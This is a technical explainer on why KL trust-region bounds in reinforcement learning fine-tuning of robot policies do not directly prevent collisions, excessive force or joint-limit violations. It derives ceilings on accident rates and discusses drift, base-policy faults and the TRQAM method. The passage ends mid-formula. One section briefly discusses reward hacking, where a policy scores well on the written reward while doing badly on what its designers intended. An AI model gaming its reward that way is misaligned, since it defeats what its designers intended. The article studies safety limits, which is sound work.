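# Physical safety violations in fine-tuned robot policies that a KL trust-region bound does not directly prevent

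## Fine-tuning robot policies, KL bounds and physical safety

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a way to improve a robot's control software after its initial training. Engineers first train the software on recorded demonstrations or in simulation. The robot then practises a task, and an algorithm adjusts the software towards behaviour that earned a higher score. This practice can also undo what the initial training achieved, so many methods limit how far the new behaviour may depart from the old. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The limit applies to the probabilities of actions, but collisions, crushed objects and overloaded motors also depend on facts about the robot and its surroundings that the formula does not include.

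### Policies, rewards and returns

A robot's policy is the rule that turns measurements from its cameras, joint encoders and other sensors, supplied many times a second, into commands. It is usually a neural network, and it outputs a probability distribution over actions, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An action might be a target position for the arm or a small change in each joint angle.

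The designers also define a reward, a number attached to each step of the task. Training seeks a high return, which is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the expected return of a policy is

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t)\right],$$

where $r(s_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

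Anything the designers leave out of the reward $r$ has no influence on the return. *PF-RL* (2026), for instance, defines the fine-tuning problem with a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf gets the same reward whether or not it knocked over a vase on the way. If the route that knocks over the vase is quicker, discounting gives it a higher return.

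A Gaussian policy computes a mean action and draws the actual one from a bell curve around it. The width of the curve sets how much the robot experiments. *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts one of its fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of $e^{-5.5}$, about 0.004 in the units of the action, which keeps early practice very close to the pretrained behaviour. A flow-based policy starts from random noise and moves it step by step along a learned velocity field to produce an action. It can represent several ways of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a single bell curve would put its peak in the middle.

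A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Early VLAs such as RT-2 produced actions as discrete tokens, like words. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the later move to flow-based generation in models such as π0 and π0.5.

Many of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and execute part of it before computing the next chunk. The pretrained policy in PAC-ACT generates 100 steps and executes ten. During fine-tuning, the robot executes eight steps at ten steps per second, so new camera images cannot alter its motion for 0.8 seconds.

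### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The first stage of training produces the base policy. For robot arms, that stage is mostly imitation, or behaviour cloning, in which people demonstrate the task and the network learns to reproduce their actions. But small errors carry the robot into situations no demonstration covered, where it makes further errors. Pang and colleagues trained a policy on 800 demonstrations of a simulated task in which a probe traces the inner edge of a rubber ring. The policy succeeded 60% of the time, and doubling the number of demonstrations raised that to only 66%. Developers of walking robots rely more on simulation, where a fall does no physical damage.

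The second stage takes either of two forms, which *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares. Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation with demonstrations of the particular task. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the robot acts and the algorithm makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable. *ExToken* (2026) describes reinforcement learning fine-tuning as a recent and effective addition to VLA training, because trial and error can take a policy beyond what its demonstrators did. On the ring-tracing task, reinforcement learning fine-tuning raised success from 60% to 100% and cut the average attempt from 485 steps to 171.

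One common reason to keep a fine-tuned policy close to the old one is to prevent forgetting. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation on humanoid robots, reports that fine-tuning a walking policy degraded the natural gait it had learned in pretraining. The remedy was a term that pulls the policy back towards the expert demonstrations. The other common reason is stability, since one oversized update can wreck a policy that took days to train. Pang and colleagues add a reason closer to safety, which is the one in question here. They say that staying close keeps the policy away from actions that the base policy would not take and that "may be unsafe or unstable".

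### KL divergence

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when $P$ gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under $Q$.

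Take an arm that can reach for a cup slowly or fast. The base policy chooses slow with probability 0.9 and fast with 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the base policy is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.094 + 0.139 \approx 0.044 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies gives 0.037 instead of 0.044, so a stated bound is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution comes first. The divergence of 0.044 is small even though the fast reach has become twice as likely. The calculation uses the probabilities of the actions but not their consequences, so the result would be the same if the second action were "reach from the left" or "drive the gripper into the table".

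The KL divergence between two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction is $\|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the mean actions. Shifting the mean by one standard deviation therefore gives a divergence of half a nat, whether $\sigma$ is a tenth of a millimetre or the width of a hand.

### Bounds, clipping and penalties

A KL bound is an upper limit on the divergence, and the policies within that limit form the trust region. The name comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the 2015 method of Schulman and colleagues. Each update maximises an estimate of the improvement in return while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies at or below $\delta$. Their proof that return never falls relies on the largest divergence over all states. Constraining every state separately is impractical, so the working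 algorithm bounds the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits. The policy can therefore change greatly in a rarely visited state with little effect on that average.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and it largely replaced TRPO because it is simpler to run. PPO computes the ratio of the new probability to the old probability for each action the robot took. Once the ratio has left a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that improves the objective, that sample stops contributing to the update. This clipping is not a KL bound, though people often describe it as a trust region. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that updates driven by other samples can push a ratio further out after it has left the range. In their tests, ratios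 exceeded 4 on almost all tasks.

Even perfect clipping would not bound the KL divergence, because the ratio concerns only the sampled action and the divergence depends on all possible actions. A Gaussian policy can become far narrower and shift its mean so that the sampled action keeps its old probability density. The ratio then stays at 1 while the divergence grows without limit as the policy narrows. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), if the ratio were at least $1-\epsilon$ for every possible action, the divergence of the old policy from the new could not exceed $-\log(1-\epsilon)$, or 0.22 nats for $\epsilon = 0.2$. Practical PPO does not enforce this condition. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, showed that the gradient of the clipped objective equals that of a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample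 and jumps at the edge of the clipping range.

A penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the training objective. This discourages divergence, but the policy can still diverge if the expected gain in reward outweighs the penalty. The PPO paper includes a version that doubles $\beta$ when the divergence rises above 1.5 times a target and halves $\beta$ when it falls below the target divided by 1.5. Some updates still missed the target by a wide margin, though rarely. An enforced limit instead adjusts the training process until the measured divergence stays under a set value. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) take this approach with their TRQAM method in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, and found that with an ordinary penalty the divergence drifted well above its target.

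### Fixed and moving references

All of these methods measure divergence from a reference policy, and the choice of reference can matter more than the size of the limit. The reference is either the base policy, which stays fixed throughout fine-tuning, or the policy just before the latest update, as in TRPO and PPO. In the second case, the policy can move far from the base policy over many updates, even if each update stays within the limit.

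In a calculation by Lu and colleagues, the policy after $k$ updates is a Gaussian with unit variance and mean $kv$, so each update shifts the mean by the same vector $v$. The KL divergence between successive policies is $\|v\|^2/2$, but after $K$ updates the divergence from the starting policy is $K^2\|v\|^2/2$. With $\|v\| = 0.1$, each update has a divergence of 0.005 nats, which is within a limit of 0.01 nats per update, yet after 100 updates the policy is 50 nats from where it started. This is a worst case for drift because real updates do not all point the same way, but training is meant to push the policy steadily toward higher reward.

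Some methods measure change against both the previous policy and the frozen base policy. Pang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence from the previous policy, and also subtract from the reward a multiple of the squared distance between the current action and the one the base policy would output. The second term discourages the policy from moving away from the base policy, but both terms are penalties, so neither sets a limit on how far the policy can move.

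### Kinds of violation

A safety violation is a physical event outside a stated limit. Setting that limit for contact with people takes some thought, since a robot that hands over tools or guides a patient's arm touches people by design. *ContactRL* (2025) sets a threshold of 50 newtons for such work, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. A policy rewarded only for reaching its target exceeded the threshold in 52% of attempts. Adding terms for force, jerkiness and proximity to the reward reduced this to 0.2%.

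A new object on the table can be enough to cause a collision. *CarryOn* (2026) trained a real arm to move a carrot with nothing in the way, then put an obstacle in its path. None of 20 attempts finished without contact until the researchers added a safety filter, which checks and corrects each action. A robot can also hit itself. *SPiDR* (2025) notes that the legs of the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, can strike each other even when every joint is within its permitted range, causing falls or broken hardware.

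Excessive force is a different problem from collision because many tasks require contact. The ring-tracing probe has to press on the rubber, with a force limit of 60 newtons. In one simulated attempt, the base policy pushed the probe into the rigid table with a force of 8,452.5 newtons. The policy had no force sensor among its inputs and had reached a situation its demonstrations did not cover. After fine-tuning with a reward that penalised force, the success rate reached 100% and the highest force reading was 120.9 newtons, but 6% of attempts still exceeded the limit. A base policy has zero KL divergence from itself, so the policy that produced the 8,452.5-newton push would satisfy any KL bound that uses it as the reference.

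Robots also have limits on joint angle, speed, torque and where they may move. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) added a learned correction to a conventional controller for a simulated leg-rehabilitation robot. Tracking error on a circular path fell from 21.7 to 12.1 millimetres, but joint-limit violations rose from 47 to 102, partly because the path ran along the limit of one joint.

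Robot policies can easily exceed torque limits when nothing in training discourages it. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a legged robot exceeded its knee torque limit 13.92% of the time when trained without the relevant constraints and 0.006% of the time when trained with them. The consequences of exceeding a limit depend on the machine. On the bicycle robot in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), too much current triggers a protective shutdown, and landing too fast can fracture the frame.

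*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes falling as an inherent risk of humanoid robots that no existing method fully prevents. It trains a Unitree G1 to turn onto its side as it falls and cushion the impact with an arm.

Finally, a robot can complete its task but damage the object it was handling. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator add-on that gives each object a health score of 100 and subtracts from it when a load, temperature or amount of liquid exceeds the object's threshold. A squeezed egg and a laptop under a spilled drink both lose health, whereas an ordinary simulator records both attempts as successes if the objects end up in the right place.

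### During training and afterwards

Violations can happen during a robot's training or after it has ended, and the causes differ. During training, the robot has to try actions whose results are unknown. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) observes that such exploration easily upsets a humanoid's balance, so laboratories usually hang the robot from a gantry, which restricts its movement. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) instead confines random exploration to a learned world model, while the physical humanoid executes only its policy's mean action.

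The finished policy often runs without exploration noise, so it may move more gently than it did during training. It also runs for much longer, among people and objects that were not in the laboratory. Training entirely in simulation prevents physical accidents during training but does not show whether the policy will cause them afterwards. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, policies fine-tuned on data with safety annotations each broke a safety rule in between 6% and 21% of their successful attempts.

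Some evidence suggests that policies further from the base policy are more dangerous. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned VLAs by changing the distribution of the noise from which the model generates actions. Distributions far from the original were tolerable in simulation, but on real arms they accompanied unsafe motions and emergency stops. In one bead-placing experiment, the arm struck the table during training. This association is a reason to keep the divergence small, but a small divergence does not guarantee safety. As they note in their appendix, a limit on the noise implies a limit on collisions, forces or joint angles only under further assumptions about the action generator, the controller, the environment and the set of states that count as safe. An explicit constraint, such as a budget on expected safety cost, is at least defined in terms of the physical event it is meant to limit, whereas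 a KL bound is defined only in terms of distributions.

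## Theory: what a KL bound guarantees about accidents

A KL bound on a policy's action probabilities also limits how often accidents can happen. The base policy's accident rate, the length of an attempt and the divergence at each step determine a ceiling on the fine-tuned policy's accident rate. This ceiling applies to every kind of accident, including unforeseen ones, because the proof doesn't depend on what the accident is. The ceiling is low when the divergence over a whole attempt is a small fraction of a nat. At KL budgets that have worked well for training robot policies, it can be too high to rule out any accident rate.

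### From divergence to accident rate

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. The base policy gives a probability distribution $Q$ over trajectories, and the fine-tuned policy gives another, $P$. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is $D$. Each trajectory either contains an accident, meaning any safety violation of interest, or does not. An accident has probability $q$ under the base policy and $p$ under the fine-tuned one.

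Now sort the trajectories into those with an accident and those without. The divergence splits exactly into

$$D = \mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) + p\,D_{\text{acc}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{safe}},$$

where

$$\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes. $D_{\text{acc}}$ compares the two policies only within the accident trajectories, and $D_{\text{safe}}$ does the same for the rest. Neither can be negative, so

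$$\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) \le D.$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that throwing away detail never increases a KL divergence. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general inequality from a split of this kind. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) states that $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)$ never falls as $p$ rises above $q$. The highest accident rate compatible with $D$ is therefore the value of $p$ above $q$ at which $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)$ reaches $D$.

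Suppose the base policy has an accident in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and the trajectory divergence is 0.1 nats. Trying $p = 0.0375$ gives

$$0.0375 \ln 37.5 + 0.9625 \ln\frac{0.9625}{0.999} \approx 0.1359 - 0.0358 = 0.1001,$$

which is just over the budget. The ceiling is therefore slightly lower, at about 3.7%. That is a real guarantee, though it allows accidents to become 37 times as frequent. To guarantee that the rate at most doubles, the trajectory divergence would have to stay below 0.0004 nats.

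The same inequality also applies to task success, where it gives the minimum divergence needed for a given improvement. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it this way for language models that learn to answer more problems correctly. On the ring-tracing task described earlier, fine-tuning raised success from 60% to 100%, which requires a trajectory divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. By itself, a KL bound of 0.51 nats could still let the probability of an accident rise from 1 in 1,000 to as much as 13%.

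The inequality also limits how much safer a policy can become. If the base policy has accidents in half of its attempts, a fine-tuned policy within 0.1 nats of it must still have them in at least 28%.

### Pinsker's inequality

A simpler and looser limit comes from Pinsker's inequality:

$$|p - q| \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

The inequality holds for every event, so it also bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At 0.1 nats, the right-hand side is 0.224, and the ceiling on the probability of the 1-in-1,000 accident becomes 22.5% instead of 3.7%. At 2 nats, the right-hand side reaches 1, so the inequality no longer limits the accident's probability.

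Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare accidents because it ignores the base rate. It gives the same minimum divergence for a rise from 0.1% to 10.1% as for a rise from 45% to 55%, although the first requires a far larger divergence. To guarantee through Pinsker's inequality that a 1-in-1,000 accident rate at most doubles, the divergence must stay below 0.000002 nats, a limit about 200 times smaller than the one from the exact calculation.

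Both limits apply only where someone has measured the divergence and the base rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models. It uses Pinsker's inequality to show that an average divergence of $\bar\kappa$ changes the rate of unsafe answers by at most $\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}$ if the prompts and context stay the same. The training prompts included a safety instruction and the test prompts did not, so the small divergences recorded in training gave no limit on the rate of unsafe answers in the tests. Likewise, a divergence measured in a laboratory does not limit a robot's accident rate in a kitchen it has never seen.

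### Adding up the steps

Training methods usually bound the divergence of each action, so a ceiling on accidents requires a way to get from single actions to trajectories. The probability of a trajectory under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and $\mathcal{P}$ describes how the environment responds to an action. The base policy $\pi_0$ faces the same starting states and the same environment. Those factors cancel when one divides the two probabilities, and only the policies remain. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the chain rule:

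$$D = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves the general form for sequences of tokens, with each average taken over histories drawn from the first distribution. For a robot, these histories are the states the fine-tuned policy visits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) uses the same average to define the divergence between two policies.

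For Gaussian policies of equal width, a divergence of 0.01 nats per step means the mean action shifts by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Over an attempt of 200 steps, which lasts 20 seconds at ten steps a second, the divergence adds up to 2 nats, and the ceiling on the probability of the 1-in-1,000 accident rises to about 39%.

The table gives the highest accident rate compatible with three trajectory divergences, for base policies of different quality.

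| Base accident rate | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 3.7% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 2.3% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 18% |

Making the base policy a thousand times safer lowers the ceiling at 2 nats only from 39% to 18%, because the divergence needed to make an accident likely grows with the logarithm of $1/q$. The accident can become certain once $D$ reaches $\ln(1/q)$, which is 6.9 nats for a 1-in-1,000 accident, or 69 seconds of motion at the rate in the example.

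The chain rule also requires averaging over the states that the fine-tuned policy visits. An average over another policy's states can miss those where the fine-tuned policy has changed most. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) handles a mismatch of this kind by multiplying the measured divergence by the largest ratio, across all states, between how often the two policies visit a state. This ratio can be very large if fine-tuning takes the robot to states the other policy rarely visited.

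The bound also depends on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. TRPO puts the old policy first and averages over its states. A trajectory bound in that order gives $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \le D$, with the accident rates swapped. If the old policy's accident rate is 1 in 1,000, the fine-tuned policy's rate can then be as high as 10% at 0.1 nats and 87% at 2 nats, compared with 3.7% and 39% when the fine-tuned policy comes first.

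### When the worst case can occur

The accident rate reaches the ceiling when $D_{\text{acc}}$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$ are both zero. The fine-tuned policy then differs from the base policy only in how often it has accidents. The relative frequencies of different accidents are unchanged, and so are those of different safe attempts.

This is easy to arrange with a single decision. Suppose the base policy drives the gripper into the table with probability 0.001. Raising that probability to just under 0.0375 and shrinking all the others by a common factor gives a KL divergence of exactly 0.1 nats. The same construction works for longer attempts if the starting state is fixed, the environment responds deterministically to each action, and the policy can keep track of the time and of what has already happened.

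A policy cannot raise the probability of chance events in its environment, such as an object being slippery or a person walking past, so the true worst case is usually below the ceiling. A neural network with a Gaussian output may also be unable to represent the worst-case policy. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies a related problem in which the environment's probabilities are uncertain within a KL limit. In that problem, the worst-case probability is exactly the solution of $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q) = D$, as long as $D$ is below $\ln(1/q)$.

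The ceiling applies to the most dangerous policy within the budget. Training may produce a much safer one, so the ceiling does not predict the trained policy's accident risk.

### Accidents that the base policy never has

If an accident is impossible under the base policy, then $q = 0$, and any positive $p$ makes the divergence infinite. The accident therefore stays impossible under every policy with a finite trajectory divergence from the base policy in the same environment. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance when limiting a policy. A total variation limit of 0.05 would allow the same accident to happen with a probability of up to 5%.

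This protection also depends on the order of the policies in the KL divergence. If the base policy comes first, an accident that was impossible under the base policy can reach a probability of $1 - e^{-D}$ after fine-tuning, which is 9.5% when the bound $D$ is 0.1 nats.

A Gaussian policy gives every action some probability, so it rarely makes anything impossible. An action at least five standard deviations from the mean in a given direction has a probability of about 3 in 10 million at each step. The KL bound can still be a strong obstacle to making such actions common, since moving the mean that far would add 12.5 nats of divergence in one step. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that very narrow Gaussian reference policies can produce divergences large enough to cause arithmetic overflow. But the bound is only this strong an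 obstacle for actions many standard deviations from the mean.

Testing cannot show that $q$ is zero. After 1,000 attempts without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a KL bound of 0.1 nats would allow that rate to grow to 5.2%. When an accident is impossible, the reason is more often the machine than the policy. If the motor controller caps the speed of a joint, no policy can exceed the cap, with or without a KL bound.

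### The TRPO performance bound

The best-known theorem about trust regions concerns return rather than accidents. Before an update, the algorithm has only data that the old policy collected, and it uses them to estimate the return of a candidate policy. The estimate, $L$, relies on the advantage of each action, which is how much better that action does than the old policy's average in the same state. It is inexact because it assumes that the new policy will visit states as often as the old one did. Schulman and colleagues proved that

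$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. If the estimated gain exceeds the subtracted term, the return is certain to improve.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, or the horizon, is roughly the number of future steps that affect the return, and the subtracted term grows with its square. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient is 39,600 times $\epsilon$. A maximum divergence of only 0.01 nats makes the subtracted term 396 times $\epsilon$, so the guarantee is uninformative if the return lies between 0 and 1 and the largest advantage is near 1. Schulman and colleagues observed that using the theoretical coefficient would make the updates very small, which is why TRPO sets a fixed limit instead.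 *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives a guarantee that uses the average divergence rather than the maximum. Its subtracted term still grows with the square of the horizon, and it depends on the square root of the divergence, which shrinks more slowly than the divergence itself.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that TRPO's guarantee about return holds with the two policies in either order in the KL divergence. The proof uses total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds using either divergence. The order does, however, considerably change the upper bound on the probability of a rare accident.

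Later bounds grow more slowly with the horizon $T$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, considered language-model outputs of 4,096 tokens with a maximum divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. When the reward is at most 1, the classical bound, which grows with $T^2$, allows the estimate to be wrong by up to 1,677. Their bounds, which grow with $T^{3/2}$ and $T$, reduce this to 35.0 and 8.2.

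For the 200-step example at 0.01 nats per step, the classical formula in Li and colleagues' paper gives an error bound of 398, whereas the ceiling on the accident rate was 39%. The accident calculation does better because it compares the two policies directly instead of bounding the error of an estimate. It also depends only on the sum of the divergences, while the bounds on the estimate depend on the largest divergence at any single step. Li and colleagues proved that no function of the sum can control that maximum.

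A policy with a guarantee of higher return can still cause more accidents if the reward does not account for them. Constrained policy optimisation addresses this by applying a similar bound to a separate safety cost.

### TRQAM: enforcing a KL budget

All of these guarantees assume that the divergence stays within its limit. TRQAM, the method of Dong and colleagues, is a good test of what a well-enforced KL budget can achieve. It fine-tunes flow-based policies using a critic, a network that predicts the return of each action, to steer generation towards better actions. The critic's predictions are sometimes wrong, and the budget limits how far these errors can pull the policy from its pretrained behaviour.

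TRQAM adds fresh random noise during generation, so each decision follows a random path from initial noise to finished action. The path-space KL is the divergence between the fine-tuned policy's paths and the base policy's. Since the action is the end point of the path, the data-processing inequality applies again, and the divergence between the two policies' action distributions cannot exceed the path-space KL. In tests on a synthetic mixture of Gaussians, the action divergence was at least about 40% of the path-space KL. On another synthetic distribution it fell as low as 23%, so the path-space KL can be several times larger than the action divergence.

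Let $\tau$ run from 0 to 1 as an action takes shape. A learned control $u$ pushes the path away from the one that the base policy would follow. Over a short interval $h$, it shifts the mean by $h\sigma u$, while the added noise has variance $h\lambda\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the control and $\lambda$ is an adjustable number. The formula for Gaussians of equal width then gives a divergence of

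$$\frac{\|h\sigma u\|^2}{2h\lambda\sigma^2} = \frac{h\|u\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Adding up the intervals and letting them shrink gives the theorem that Dong and colleagues prove:

$$D_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2\,d\tau.$$

Training minimises $\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\int\|u\|^2 d\tau\big] - \mathbb{E}[\text{critic value}]$. By the theorem, the first term equals $\lambda D_{\text{path}}$, so $\lambda$ is the weight on the divergence. It is also the dual variable in the problem of maximising the critic's expected value while $D_{\text{path}}$ stays within a budget, so it measures how much the best achievable value rises per extra nat of budget. A higher $\lambda$ also weakens the control inside the generation process, because TRQAM keeps the total noise fixed and $\sigma$ must fall as $\lambda$ rises.

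After each training step, TRQAM estimates the path-space KL from the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained velocity fields, which the algorithm has already computed for another purpose. It smooths the estimate into a running average $\overline{D}_n$ and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_n + 0.01\,(\overline{D}_n - \text{budget})\}.$$

When the policy exceeds the KL budget, $\lambda$ rises and the next updates are more conservative. In a test with a budget of 0.5 nats across ten groups of simulated tasks, the running average differed from the budget by 5.0% on average, and by at most 12.7% for 95% of the time. Dong and colleagues state that the policy does not meet the budget exactly at every iteration, because the estimate is noisy and the critic, the policy and $\lambda$ all change together.

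On 50 tasks from OGBench, a simulated benchmark of navigation and object manipulation, TRQAM succeeded in 68% of attempts after training on recorded data. The strongest competing method reached 46%, and QAM, the earlier method that TRQAM extends, reached 35% with a fixed weight. Dong and colleagues tuned the budget separately for each group of tasks, but a single budget of 0.5 nats still gave 63%. They measured success, not safety violations, so these results do not show whether the tighter control made the robots' movements safer. They conclude that a KL bound "does not rule out unsafe behavior" after deployment and that safety filters and careful evaluation are still necessary.

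TRQAM's budget covers the generation of one action or action chunk, not a whole attempt. In one of the block-moving tasks, an attempt can last 500 steps and the policy outputs five actions at a time, which makes 100 decisions if the robot executes each chunk in full. At 0.5 nats each, the total can reach 50 nats, far above the 6.9 nats at which a 1-in-1,000 accident can become certain. The smallest budget that Dong and colleagues tested, on a different set of manipulation tasks, was 0.01 nats. Over 100 decisions, that adds up to 1 nat, which would still allow the accident rate to rise from 0.1% to 22%. Even that figure assumes that the budget holds on average over the states the fine-tuned policy visits, whereas TRQAM averages over states from its stored training data.

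## Theory: how a policy can become unsafe within its KL bound

A fine-tuned policy can become dangerous in several ways while its KL divergence stays within the limit. Some of these failures can happen even under a strict bound, which limits divergence from the fixed base policy in every state. Others can happen only under a looser bound, such as one that measures divergence from the previous policy or averages it over training data. Developers can prevent failures of the latter kind by enforcing a strict bound, but they need some other protection against the rest.

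### Direction and scale

For example, a robot might press a probe against a surface that pushes back with 50 newtons for every millimetre of indentation. The base policy aims 0.4 millimetres below the surface, which gives a force of 20 newtons. During training, the policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres to the probe's height. After training, the robot executes the policy's mean action without noise.

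Now fine-tuning shifts the mean by 1 millimetre. By the formula for Gaussians of equal width, the divergence is

$$\frac{1^2}{2 \times 2^2} = 0.125 \text{ nats}.$$

Equal downward and upward shifts have the same divergence. The downward shift pushes the probe 1.4 millimetres into the surface and raises the force to 70 newtons, above the 60-newton limit of the ring-tracing task described earlier. The upward shift leaves the probe 0.6 millimetres clear of the surface, with zero force. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a pick-and-place robot. A slight change in the hand's movement counts the same in a KL trust region as a reversal of that movement if the probabilities change by the same amount.

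The formula measures the shift in standard deviations instead of millimetres, as *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. If the probe's noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres, 0.125 nats would allow a shift of only 0.05 millimetres, or 2.5 newtons of force. A KL bound can therefore keep physical changes small when the policy's standard deviation is very small. But engineers choose the standard deviation to suit exploration, and the formula doesn't include the stiffness of the surface.

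This example is consistent with the ceiling on accident rates. With noise, the base policy exceeds 60 newtons in 34% of its draws and the fine-tuned policy in 54%, which is below the 59% that the ceiling allows at 0.125 nats. Without noise, the robot goes from never exceeding the limit to always exceeding it, and even a strict bound on the training-time policy does not prevent this. The ceiling for the noisy policies does not apply here because, as Lu and colleagues point out, two deterministic policies have infinite divergence if their actions differ. They also ran their own fine-tuned policies in simulation without sampling, using the mean of the learned noise distribution.

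### Base policies that are already unsafe

An unsafe base policy, such as the one in the ring-tracing task, passes any KL test that uses it as the reference. A tight bound can also preserve a fault that fine-tuning would otherwise remove. Suppose the base policy presses 1.5 millimetres into the surface, with a force of 75 newtons. Meeting the 60-newton limit requires raising the mean by 0.3 millimetres, which produces a divergence of 0.011 nats. Strictly enforcing a bound of 0.01 nats stops the correction at 0.28 millimetres, where the force is still 61 newtons, whereas looser enforcement could let the policy reach the limit.

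The same dependence on the base policy appears in work on reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward its designers wrote but badly on what they wanted. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as the true reward falling below the base policy's. They prove that a suitable penalty on departures from the base policy can prevent this. The guarantee is useful when the base policy is acceptable, but if the base policy is dangerous, a robot can improve on it and still be unsafe.

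### Many small updates

When the reference policy moves with each update, as in TRPO and PPO, small steps can add up. Lu and colleagues' calculation, described earlier, implies that $K$ equal updates in one direction give a divergence from the base policy $K^2$ times that of a single update. For the probe, a limit of 0.01 nats per update allows a shift of 0.28 millimetres. Three downward updates of this size raise the force from 20 to 62 newtons. Each update stays within the limit, but together they bring the divergence from the base policy to 0.09 nats.

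Updates in random, unrelated directions would partly cancel, so the divergence would grow on average with $K$ instead of $K^2$. After 100 updates of 0.005 nats each, it would average 0.5 nats instead of 50. Real training probably falls between these cases, and a consistent error in the reward would bring it closer to $K^2$ growth by pushing the updates in the same direction.

Many algorithms also reward entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are, and this does not stop the drift. Lu and colleagues compare two formulas for a Gaussian with means $m_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$. Its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian is

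$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(m_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right),$$

and its entropy is

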